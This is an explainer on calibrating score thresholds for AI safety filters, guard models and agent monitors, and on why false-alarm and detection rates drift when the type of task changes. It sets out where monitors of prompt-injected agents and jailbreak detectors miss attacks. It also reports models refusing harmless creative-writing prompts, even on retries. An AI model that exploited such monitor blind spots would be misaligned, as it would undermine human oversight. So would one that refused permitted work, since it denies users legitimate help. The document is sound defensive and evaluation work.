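# Distribution shift in deployed AI systems: when calibrated safety thresholds stop transferring across task types

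## How a safety threshold is set and what its calibration guarantees

Many safeguards on AI systems compare a score with a threshold. A classifier computes the score from a user's request, a model's answer or the model's internal states. When the score passes the threshold, the system blocks the text, sends it to a human reviewer or declines to answer. Here, a higher score always means more suspicion or less certainty.

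Engineers use a sample of past cases to choose a threshold that keeps errors within a limit, for instance at most 5 false alarms per 100 harmless requests, and then apply it to unlabelled traffic. Distribution shift is a difference between the sample and that traffic. A common source is a change of task type, such as when a safeguard tuned on mathematics questions is used to score poems, code or medical advice. Whether the 5% limit still holds there depends on the assumptions behind it.

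### A filter with one score and two errors

*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on controlling false alarms in language-model classifiers, uses the example of a filter for phishing emails. A language model scores each email, and the mail system holds back every email that scores above the threshold.

The filter can hold back a legitimate email or let a phishing email through. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of phishing emails that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so unless the scores of the two groups barely overlap, a company has to fix one rate and accept the resulting value of the other. It usually fixes the FPR, because legitimate emails vastly outnumber phishing emails. In the example from *ConformalGuard*, an FPR of 1% sends analysts 500 legitimate emails every day.

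Fixing the FPR requires only harmless examples. The company collects a calibration set of emails that someone has checked and found legitimate and that were not used to train the filter. It scores these emails and sets the threshold at the (1−α) quantile of the scores, where α is the FPR budget. For α = 5%, this is the score that 95% of the legitimate emails do not exceed. This keeps the FPR near 5% but does not control the TPR, because the calibration set contains no phishing emails.

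That 5% is the nominal rate. It can differ from the realised rate, which is the share of legitimate emails the filter flags in use.

### Matching probabilities, good ranking and a kept budget

"Calibrated" also has a meaning that involves no threshold. In this sense, a filter is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the emails it gives a 70% chance of being phishing are phishing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, state this as a condition that the probability of a label, given the model's output, equals that output. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. *On Calibration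 of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses this measure for guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

A model's probabilities can match observed frequencies and still be useless for telling inputs apart. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the extreme case of a predictor that assigns every input the base rate. If 2% of emails are phishing, a filter that scores every email 0.02 is perfectly calibrated in this sense but cannot tell phishing from legitimate email. Good probabilities also don't determine the error rate at a threshold. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard corrections that engineers apply to a model's probabilities after training, improve them on average, but *ConformalGuard* notes that neither comes with a finite-sample guarantee on the false positive rate.

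Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻), where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a harmful and a harmless case. This formula contains no threshold. Adding 0.3 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but it might make a filter with a fixed threshold flag many more cases. AUROC also averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, so it carries little information about the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which alone determine where a threshold with a 5% false positive rate falls.

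Gao's experiments illustrate how much a monitor's ranking ability, measured by AUROC, can differ from its detection rate at a given threshold. One used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using AI agents encounter malicious instructions planted in their tools' output. A probe that read the agent's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance, and so labels the test as having too few. On a set of high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with text features reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at its 5% threshold. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run on a third dataset, changing the training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised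 the detection rate at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%. A high AUROC gives reason to hope that a good threshold exists, but it is not evidence that any particular threshold will stay within its false-alarm budget.

### Conformal risk control

The quantile of a small sample is only an estimate, so the plain quantile rule needs a correction. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides one that covers false positives and many other kinds of error. The method uses a calibration set to pick a threshold that keeps the expected error on the next case at or below a chosen limit, ε. For false positives, the error is 1 when the filter flags a harmless case and 0 when it does not, and ε is the same limit as α above. With n harmless calibration cases, the procedure runs as follows.

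1. Take a candidate threshold and compute the empirical risk: the share of the n harmless cases that score above it.
2. Multiply that share by n/(n+1), and add 1/(n+1).
3. Keep the candidate if the result is at most ε.
4. Use the lowest threshold that passes, since a lower threshold catches more harmful cases.

In one line, the condition is:

n/(n+1) × empirical risk + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

The fractions come from expanding the group of n cases to n+1 by including the case that has yet to arrive, and counting that case in advance as a false alarm.

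Now take 99 legitimate emails and ε = 0.05. If k of the 99 score above the candidate threshold, the left-hand side is (99/100) × (k/99) + 1/100, which is (k+1)/100. That stays within 0.05 as long as k is at most 4. So the threshold goes at the fifth-highest of the 99 scores, and the filter flags only emails that score strictly higher. (With fewer than 19 emails even k = 0 fails, and no usable threshold exists.)

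If a new legitimate email is the same sort of email as the 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It sets off a false alarm only if it lands among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds even for a terrible filter, although such a filter catches very little phishing.

The general proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues follows the same steps. If we could choose a threshold using all n+1 cases, so that their average error was at most ε, the new case's expected error would also be at most ε, because it is equally likely to be any of the n+1. The real procedure has to assume the worst about the new case, so its threshold is never lower than this one, and its error therefore cannot be larger. That last step works only if the error never rises as the threshold goes up, which is true of false positives. The paper gives examples in which the method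 fails almost completely for an error measure that can go up and down. With continuous scores, the correction leaves the average FPR at most 1/(n+1) below the budget, or one percentage point with 99 emails.

The precise term for "the same sort of email" is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. In practice, swapping a calibration email for one from today's inbox would not change the statistics. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

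### Control on average and control with high probability

The 5% guarantee is an average over random draws of both the next email and the 99 calibration emails. A company draws only one calibration set, so if that set contains too few odd-looking newsletters, the threshold will be too low and the filter's error rate will stay above 5% until someone recalibrates it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone runs the procedure twice with fresh calibration sets, checks each result on unlimited data, and gets two different error rates.

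For independent scores without ties, the realised FPR follows a beta distribution across calibration draws. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution. For 99 emails with 4 above the threshold, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of exactly 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The realised FPR exceeds 5% in about 44% of calibration draws, which most people probably wouldn't expect from a threshold "calibrated to 5%".

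With more calibration data, the error rate varies less from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on medical images, setting a 10% limit on the share of a polyp that a segmentation model misses. With 1,000 calibration images, the mean error over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

An operator who finds a 44% chance of overshooting too high can instead require control with high probability, meaning that at most a small fraction δ of calibration draws produce a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds the budget. Gao does this by moving the threshold up the ranking of harmless scores until the 95% upper bound of the beta distribution is within the budget. With 100 harmless cases and a budget of 5%, only 1 may score above the threshold, compared with 4 under the average rule. The higher threshold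 catches fewer harmful cases. The guarantee also requires a stronger assumption, since Gao notes that exchangeability without independence is not enough for this kind of bound.

### One threshold for mathematics and another for red teaming

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tried both forms of control on language models in July 2026. Their monitor follows a model's output as it unfolds. After each step a verifier, usually a separate model, estimates whether the text so far is correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score passes a single threshold, which stays the same for every step. (The original scores measure safety and trigger an alarm when they drop; reversing the sign turns them into scores of suspicion.)

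They counted false alarms per whole answer, so a safe answer is falsely flagged if any one of its steps sets off the alarm. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of steps. Gao calculates that a false positive rate of 5% per check becomes 40% per task when the task involves ten independent checks. Calibrating the threshold on whole answers accounts for this increase.

For factual correctness, the team used solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which got only 26% right. Another model, o3-mini, labelled the solutions by comparing their final answers with the reference solutions. The verifier was a Qwen process reward model, which rates individual steps of a mathematical argument. For harmful output, the team used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried over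 several turns to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The labels came from ratings of whether the attack had succeeded, and the scores came from the guard model Llama Guard. For FineHarm, a second harm dataset made up of single exchanges, the team used a small Qwen model that its developers had fine-tuned to detect harm token by token.

On all three datasets, conformal risk control kept the false-alarm rate within budget on average, and the high-probability rule kept it under budget across the range of ten runs. Schirmer and colleagues compared these rules with two versions of e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that learns a separate statistical model for every step. One version exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral's solutions. Both versions caught more of the wrong solutions than the simple threshold did, but they caught them later. The simple threshold raised its alarms about halfway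 through the text.

The detection rate (TPR) varied much more than the false-alarm rate. It came close to 1 on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained on the dataset's own training examples, but stayed below 0.8 on the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard had no such training. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take less compute, the TPR at a false-alarm rate near 30% fell from above 0.9 to around 0.5. The same procedure can instead cap missed detections if it is calibrated only on unsafe examples. They did this on MATH, and the cap held, but the false-alarm rate was high whenever the cap was tight.

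This is decent evidence that the method works when its calibration examples are exchangeable with the data in deployment, as it assumes. The experiments satisfied this assumption by design, because the mathematics threshold was both calibrated and tested on MATH, and the red-teaming threshold on red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues do not report testing a threshold from one task on another. Each task had a different verifier, so the scores would not have shared a scale.

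### What each kind of shift removes

When the assumption fails, the actual false-alarm rate can be far higher than the nominal rate. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the main activation probe's threshold was set for 10% false alarms, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). An unlucky calibration draw is a poor explanation, since Gao calculates only a 0.17% probability that one would produce 14 or more false alarms. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), thresholds that had flagged none of 192 calibration replies flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's on new legitimate tasks.

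Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, after a shift, the expected error can exceed the budget by at most the sum of each calibration case's total variation distance from the new case. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) For 99 cases at a distance of 0.01 each, the sum is 0.99, and adding the budget puts the limit on the FPR above 100%. Real shifts often do less harm than this worst case, but an operator who doesn't know what kind of shift has occurred has no useful guarantee.

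Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and now has to sort cartoons. The images look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Similarly, the labels in a safeguard's calibration set remain correct, but the harmless examples no longer represent the harmless traffic, so a threshold set at their 95% quantile no longer guarantees the bound on the false positive rate (FPR). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weighting each calibration case by the density ratio, meaning how much more common such an input is in deployment than in the calibration set, restores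 control on average if the ratio is known.

Label shift changes the share of harmful cases but not what harmful or harmless cases look like. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. A threshold set only on harmless cases keeps its FPR under label shift, because those cases have not changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the equivalent result for methods that calibrate separately on each label. However, the model's probabilities become inaccurate. In one of their simulations, two classes are equally common at calibration, but one later makes up 80% of cases. By Bayes' rule, an input that the old model gave a 50% chance of belonging to that class now has an 80% chance. The share of alarms that are justified also changes, as does any error rate that an operator has budgeted across harmful and harmless cases together.

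Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies by region within the United States. For a safety filter, a detailed description of a poisoning might be acceptable in a crime novel but alarming in a conversation about a relative. The threshold may still flag 5% of the texts that the original labellers called harmless, but that guarantee does not apply to the texts that count as harmless now.

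Unlabelled data cannot repair this, so someone has to label examples from the new setting. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat overnight, but the pictures stay the same. Nobody could discover the switch from the pictures. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if the shift can take any form, no method can always recover the correct quantile for each class without labels.

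## Why one threshold gives different error rates on different tasks

A fixed threshold can give different false-positive rates (FPRs) on different tasks because the FPR depends on where a task's harmless scores lie. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents before answering a question, the system answers once a score for "answerability" crosses a threshold. The median raw score differed by as much as 0.352 across the paper's question sets, so the same raw threshold fell at very different points of the score distribution.

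### Mathematics and stories: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A filter scores requests to an AI system for harmfulness. On harmless mathematics questions, its scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). An engineer wants a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, so she sets the threshold at 2.326, because 1% of these scores lie above it.

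The company then starts allowing creative writing on the system. Harmless stories often include knives, poisonings and liars, so suppose they score one point higher on average, with distribution N(1,1). The threshold is now only 1.326 standard deviations above the average for harmless stories, so the filter flags 9.2% of them. This is about nine times the rate for harmless mathematics questions, even though the filter has not changed.

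Stories may also vary more than mathematics questions, since they range from limericks to war novels. If the standard deviation of their scores is 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold is only 0.88 standard deviations above the average, and the filter flags 18.8% of harmless stories.

The scores of harmful requests can also shift between tasks. Suppose they follow N(3,1) in mathematics sessions, where a request for a bomb recipe stands out. The filter then catches 75% of them. In creative writing, the same request might be framed as a scene in a thriller and look less unusual. If harmful requests score N(2,1) there, the filter catches only 37%.

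Moving a threshold within one task trades false alarms against missed cases, but changing the task can increase both. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* reports a similar result. For one model, the threshold that had allowed false alarms to return on new tasks also reduced the number of harmful cases detected from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

The FPR can also fall. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on one collection of images and text and applied them to another. The average FPR rose to between 17% and 20%, but with one prompt for a Llama model it dropped from 5.0% to 1.1%. A lower FPR isn't necessarily an improvement, because the scores of harmful cases may have dropped too, causing the classifier to miss more of them.

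### What the average hides

Suppose that 95% of the harmless requests in the invented example are mathematics and 5% are creative writing. The overall FPR is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 9.2% = 1.4%

The writers send one request in twenty but receive about a third of all the false alarms. An operator with a budget of 1% probably wouldn't be concerned, because the overall false alarm rate is only 1.4%.

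Recalibrating on the mixed traffic gives a threshold of 2.47, which brings the overall false positive rate (FPR) back to 1% but does little for stories. Their FPR is 7.1%, compared with 0.7% for mathematics, so a harmless story is still about ten times as likely to set off the filter as a harmless mathematics question.

Gao found this pattern in the AgentDojo test of tool-using agents. A monitor that read only the visible conversation had an overall FPR of 2.67% at its 5% setting, but an FPR of 14.29% on tasks in the messaging service Slack. This is weak evidence, since both figures come from the same two false alarms. The general point doesn't depend on it, though, because a limit on the overall rate doesn't limit the rate for each group. An operator who wants a limit for each group has to set one explicitly, for instance by requiring the group with the highest rate to stay within the limit,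 and needs enough examples from every group to check it.

### Vocabulary, style and the number of good answers

Several things usually change at once when a system takes on a new task, so it is hard to say why the scores moved. In *Safe Resemblance*, the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents both changed between calibration and test, and the paper does not attribute the failure to either one alone. Some evidence on individual causes does exist.

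One reason is that a filter can learn to associate certain words with harm without learning the context that makes them harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of that name, found false positives on fragments such as "Like a gun?" and on innocent questions about romantic interest. The paper also argues that the benchmark's own label was debatable in a notable share of the false positives, so the real false positive rate may be lower than measured.

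A prompt's style can greatly affect the error rate. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran the guard model WildGuard on several sets of harmless prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions but 75.1% of a set of difficult prompts.

Creative work seems especially prone to mistaken refusals. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) asked current models to help design interactive stories. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and refused them again on several further attempts. The prompts were for tasks such as inventing puzzles and rule systems. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refused prompts went through after the researchers added that the content was fictitious, which suggests wording was part of the problem.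 The researchers could not see the filters' scores, so the cause of any single refusal is a guess.

The number of acceptable answers also affects another kind of safeguard, which makes a model abstain when its confidence is low. A sum has one correct answer, while a story can open in thousands of good ways. Suppose a model divides its probability equally among twenty suitable first words, giving each 5%. If the safeguard scores uncertainty as one minus the probability of the chosen word, each word scores 0.95. That score would be worrying for the answer to a sum, but here all twenty words are acceptable.

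*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that Qwen models had systematically lower confidence on creative-writing prompts than on general instructions or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper calls this an illustrative case study, and it had to treat one preferred story as the correct answer to each prompt. Koenitz and colleagues point out that no answer key exists for a convincing dialogue. A change of task can therefore change a confidence threshold's error rate and also, as in creative writing, make it less clear what counts as an error.

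### Long tasks and repeated checks

Many safeguards check a task repeatedly, for example after every message or every action by an agent. If one check on a harmless task has a false-positive rate of p, the chance that it stays silent is 1−p. The chance that n independent checks all stay silent is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1−p)^n

With p = 5%, this gives 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten (the figure Gao calculates), and 64.2% for twenty. The rate rises because longer tasks have more checks, while the threshold and the FPR per check stay the same.

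Real checks are rarely independent. A user's odd phrasing might set off every check in the conversation or none. Gao notes that, however the checks depend on each other, the false alarm rate per task lies between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). For ten checks at 5%, the rate is between 5%, if the false alarms always coincide, and 50%, if they never do.

In the invented example, ten independent checks on a harmless mathematics session produce a false alarm 9.6% of the time, about the same as the 9.2% rate for a single check on a harmless story. A longer session can therefore raise the false alarm rate as much as a change of subject does. When a harmless story goes through ten independent checks, both effects combine and the filter flags it 62% of the time.

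How often a monitor checks a conversation is a design choice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that score every message in an agent's conversation with monitors that score only the agent's own messages, and it counts false positives per conversation. One of its example conversations has about 70 messages. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and the checks were independent, a monitor that scored every message would flag about half of all harmless conversations of that length. A monitor that skipped the user's messages and the tool results would flag fewer at the same threshold.

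An engineer can compensate by making each check stricter. To keep the rate at 5% over ten independent checks, she needs an FPR of 0.51% per check. For twenty checks, she needs 0.26%, so a threshold that suits one length is wrong for the other. Calibrating on whole tasks, as Schirmer and colleagues did with whole answers, removes the need for this calculation, but it works only if the deployed tasks are about as long as those in the calibration set.

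### Rare harm and the value of an alarm

The share of harmful cases also differs between tasks. Like any label shift, this leaves the FPR and the TPR alone but changes precision, the share of flags that are correct. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula, with π for the share of harmful cases:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1−π) × FPR)

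If one request in 1,000 is harmful in the invented example, then 100,000 mathematics requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 75 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 999 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags are correct.

Among 100,000 creative-writing requests, the filter catches 37 harmful ones and raises about 9,230 false alarms, so only about one flag in 250 is correct. A reviewer will probably stop reading carefully long before reaching a harmful request.

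A typical test set would not reveal this. If half of the creative-writing test cases were harmful, 80% of the flags would be correct with the same filter and threshold. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

In their experiments, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the proportion of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

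*HALLMARK* (2026) reports similar figures for language models that look for fabricated citations. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. *HALLMARK* also notes that a benchmark comparison of two tools' detection rates and FPRs still holds when fabrication is rare. But an editor can't tell from that comparison alone whether even the better tool is worth using.

Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and TPR, because it changes with the share of harmful cases. They instead report the TPR at a fixed limit on the FPR. This is a sensible choice, but the limit holds only for harmless traffic like theirs.

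### Violence in a story and violence in a plan

So far, the same text has been harmless or harmful wherever it appeared, but under concept shift its label can change from one task to another. Suppose that 200 of a site's stories contain a graphic killing and that the filter flags 150 of them. All 150 flags are correct if the site bans graphic violence, but they are false alarms if it bans only help with committing violence, even though the stories' scores are the same in both cases.

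Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separated three criteria that moderation labels often mix together: whether the wording is offensive, whether the author intends harm, and whether the text contains detail that someone could act on. A crime novel might use offensive wording without any harmful intention, while politely written instructions for a poisoning could avoid offensive wording but still contain actionable detail.

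Four language models judged each text under one criterion at a time. They often flagged mild, joking or quoted language when the criterion was wording, and missed unstated hostile intentions. On a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the texts that were unsafe by wording but only 25% of those that were unsafe by intention. When the intention and actionable-detail criteria called for different verdicts on the same text, the models often gave the same verdict under both.

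The labels in this study may not be fully reliable, because GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, fixed rules turned the ratings into labels, and human annotators checked only a sample.

Writing the new rule into the filter's instructions may not solve the problem, because the filter may ignore the rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on detectors of regulatory violations. In one case, a company kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that required deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flagged the violation, but it still flagged the case after the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

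Some guard models never receive the rule, so their failure is unsurprising. But one that does receive it cited the position of the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet barely changed its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive version. Only models that reasoned step by step avoided this problem, so adding a rule to a fast filter's prompt may change its verdicts very little. Moving the threshold also can't separate a murder scene from a murder plan if both receive the same score.

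### When a new threshold helps

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operating-point failures from ranking failures. In an operating-point failure, the filter still ranks harmful cases well above most harmless ones, but the threshold is badly placed. In a ranking failure, harmful and harmless cases are so mixed in the ranking that no threshold separates them.

The scores of harmful creative-writing requests determine which of these has happened to the invented filter. In every row of this table, the scores of harmless stories follow N(1,1), and raising the threshold from 2.326 to 3.326 lowers their false positive rate from 9.2% back to 1%.

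| Scores of harmful creative-writing requests | AUROC | TPR at the old threshold | TPR at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | 0.98 | 95% | 75% |
| N(2,1) | 0.76 | 37% | 9% |
| N(1,1) | 0.50 | 9% | 1% |

If harmful requests follow N(4,1), every score has risen by one point. This is a pure operating-point failure, and the new threshold restores both of the rates that the filter had on mathematics. If harmful requests follow N(1,1), their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless requests. Any threshold then flags the same share of both, so the filter does no better than flagging requests at random.

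The example used N(2,1) for harmful requests, which falls between these extremes. The new threshold restores the FPR, but the filter now catches only 9% of harmful requests. To catch 75% again, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to 1.33, which would flag 37% of harmless stories. Most of the problem here is that the scores don't reliably rank harmful requests above harmless stories.

The FPR returns to 1% in all three rows, so a repaired FPR is no evidence that the filter still works. Someone also has to check how many harmful cases it catches. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) judged its thresholds by a two-part criterion, and the FPR was only one part. Thresholds moved unchanged from one dataset to another gave FPRs of up to 79%, against a target of 5%. After the researchers reset each threshold on harmless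 examples from the new dataset, it met both parts of the criterion in every configuration they tried.

The two failures can also occur in the same detector. Sadhu and colleagues moved an activation probe between 20 regulatory domains. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but a threshold set for a 5% FPR in one domain gave a median FPR of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of transfers. Setting a new threshold for each domain would fix this. But when they left all the safety data or all the regulatory data out of calibration, the AUROC on the omitted data was about chance, at 0.55 for safety and 0.48 for regulatory.

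A detector with a high AUROC may still catch few attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. On one family of attacks against Llama 2, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11% of attacks when its threshold was set for a 5% FPR. The realised FPR was 5.4%. Lowering the threshold until the FPR reached 7.6% raised the detection rate to 100%, so the detector is useful if the operator can tolerate about two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts. Another detector, running on Llama 3, had an AUROC of 0.09 on the same family. It scored nearly all the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary prompts, so an operator would need a different detector.

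## Confidence thresholds outside mathematics and factual questions

A safeguard can score how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. If the score is above a threshold, the system can abstain or have someone check the answer. The system's participation is the share of questions it answers, and its error budget is usually a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong, such as 10%.

Engineers can choose from several confidence scores, most of which make sense for questions with one correct answer but measure something else when many answers are acceptable.

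### What each score measures

The score that takes the least compute uses token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities. If a model answers a sum in three tokens at 99% each, the answer has a probability of 97%. A story of 300 tokens at 50% each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, however good it is.

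*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual correction for length, which takes the T-th root of the probability of an answer with T tokens. The corrected probability is 99% for the sum and 50% for the story. The story still looks far less certain because the model has many good words to choose from at every step.

Even in mathematics, engineers can calculate a confidence score in more than one way. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that they can use the tokens of the reasoning or only those of the final answer, and can combine their probabilities by different rules. A threshold set for one method doesn't carry over to another.

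Entropy accounts for all the options, including those the model did not choose. Its formula is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. Using natural logarithms, it is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1.39 if it divides the probability equally among four. In a multiple-choice test, high entropy means the model is uncertain which answer is right. The story with twenty equally likely first words has an entropy of 3.00 at the first word, even though all twenty are acceptable.

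Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If the model is able to answer the question, it should keep giving the same answer, whereas guesses tend to vary. For stories, agreement measures how similar the model's ideas are, so a model that opens every story the same way would get a very high score.

Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the samples by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. This is useful for factual questions but doesn't help much with fiction, because two good stories usually differ in meaning as well as wording.

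Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. On factual questions, a researcher can compare this number with the share of correct answers. If a model outputs 80% for a poem, the number could refer to how well the poem fits the request or how much a reader would like it, and the researcher has no answer key to check it against.

The last score comes from a verifier, often a process reward model. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's rating of a step as whether the step is correct, is logical and follows from the steps before it. These criteria suit a proof but not a plot twist, which works partly because it doesn't seem to follow from what came before.

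### Five sums and five story openings

Suppose a system prompts a model five times for 17 × 23 and gets 391 every time. It then prompts the model five times for the opening of a story and gets five good openings, about a shipwreck, a wedding, a lost dog, a trial and a power cut. The table adds two cases in which the model gets the multiplication wrong. The agreement score is one minus the share of samples in the largest matching group, so a higher score means less certainty.

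| Five samples | Agreement score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 391 every time | 0 | 0 |
| The same wrong total every time | 0 | 0 |
| Five different wrong totals | 0.8 | 1.61 |
| Five good story openings | 0.8 | 1.61 |

An engineer who works only with sums might set the threshold at 0.4, so that the system abstains when fewer than three samples agree. This catches wrong totals that vary between samples, but not a wrong total that three or more samples repeat. If the same system were asked to write stories, it would abstain every time, because three samples would never agree.

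Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the stories through, but 0.8 is the highest score that five samples can produce, so the system would then never abstain. The difference between five good openings and five wrong totals lies in what the user asked for, but both get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the question from uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance. It recommends abstaining in the first case and looking up information or training the model further in the second. Abstaining is reasonable when a factual question is ambiguous, but a request for a story leaves the answer open on purpose, so a system that followed this advice would decline most creative requests.

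*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) suggests a better yardstick, which is to use the variation among several people's replies to the same creative prompt as a measure of how open the task is. The five openings would then be a concern only if they varied much more or much less than the human replies. But an operator won't have several human replies to each prompt in ordinary traffic.

### Stated confidence on easy and hard tasks

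Stated confidence might seem to avoid some of these problems, because a model can consider the task before giving a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) lists Kadavath and colleagues (2022) among earlier researchers who suggested that language models might overcome the poor calibration of other neural networks as they grew more sophisticated.

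One study tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but a small Llama model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did well.

A likely explanation is that stated confidence varies too little with difficulty. If a model's stated confidence is always 80%, it is overconfident on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people.

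The question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test that varies only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the correct probability was 9.6%.

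Calibration varied a lot between models on this test. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8% when the true figure was 53.0%, while the corresponding figures for OpenAI's o3 were 54.1% and 54.2%. The average expected calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the other six. So a threshold on stated confidence could let through many more errors when questions get harder, even within the same subject, but how many more depends heavily on the model.

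Most of these models are now well behind the frontier, but the problem persists in newer ones. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions covering spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and unanswerable questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Several models did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

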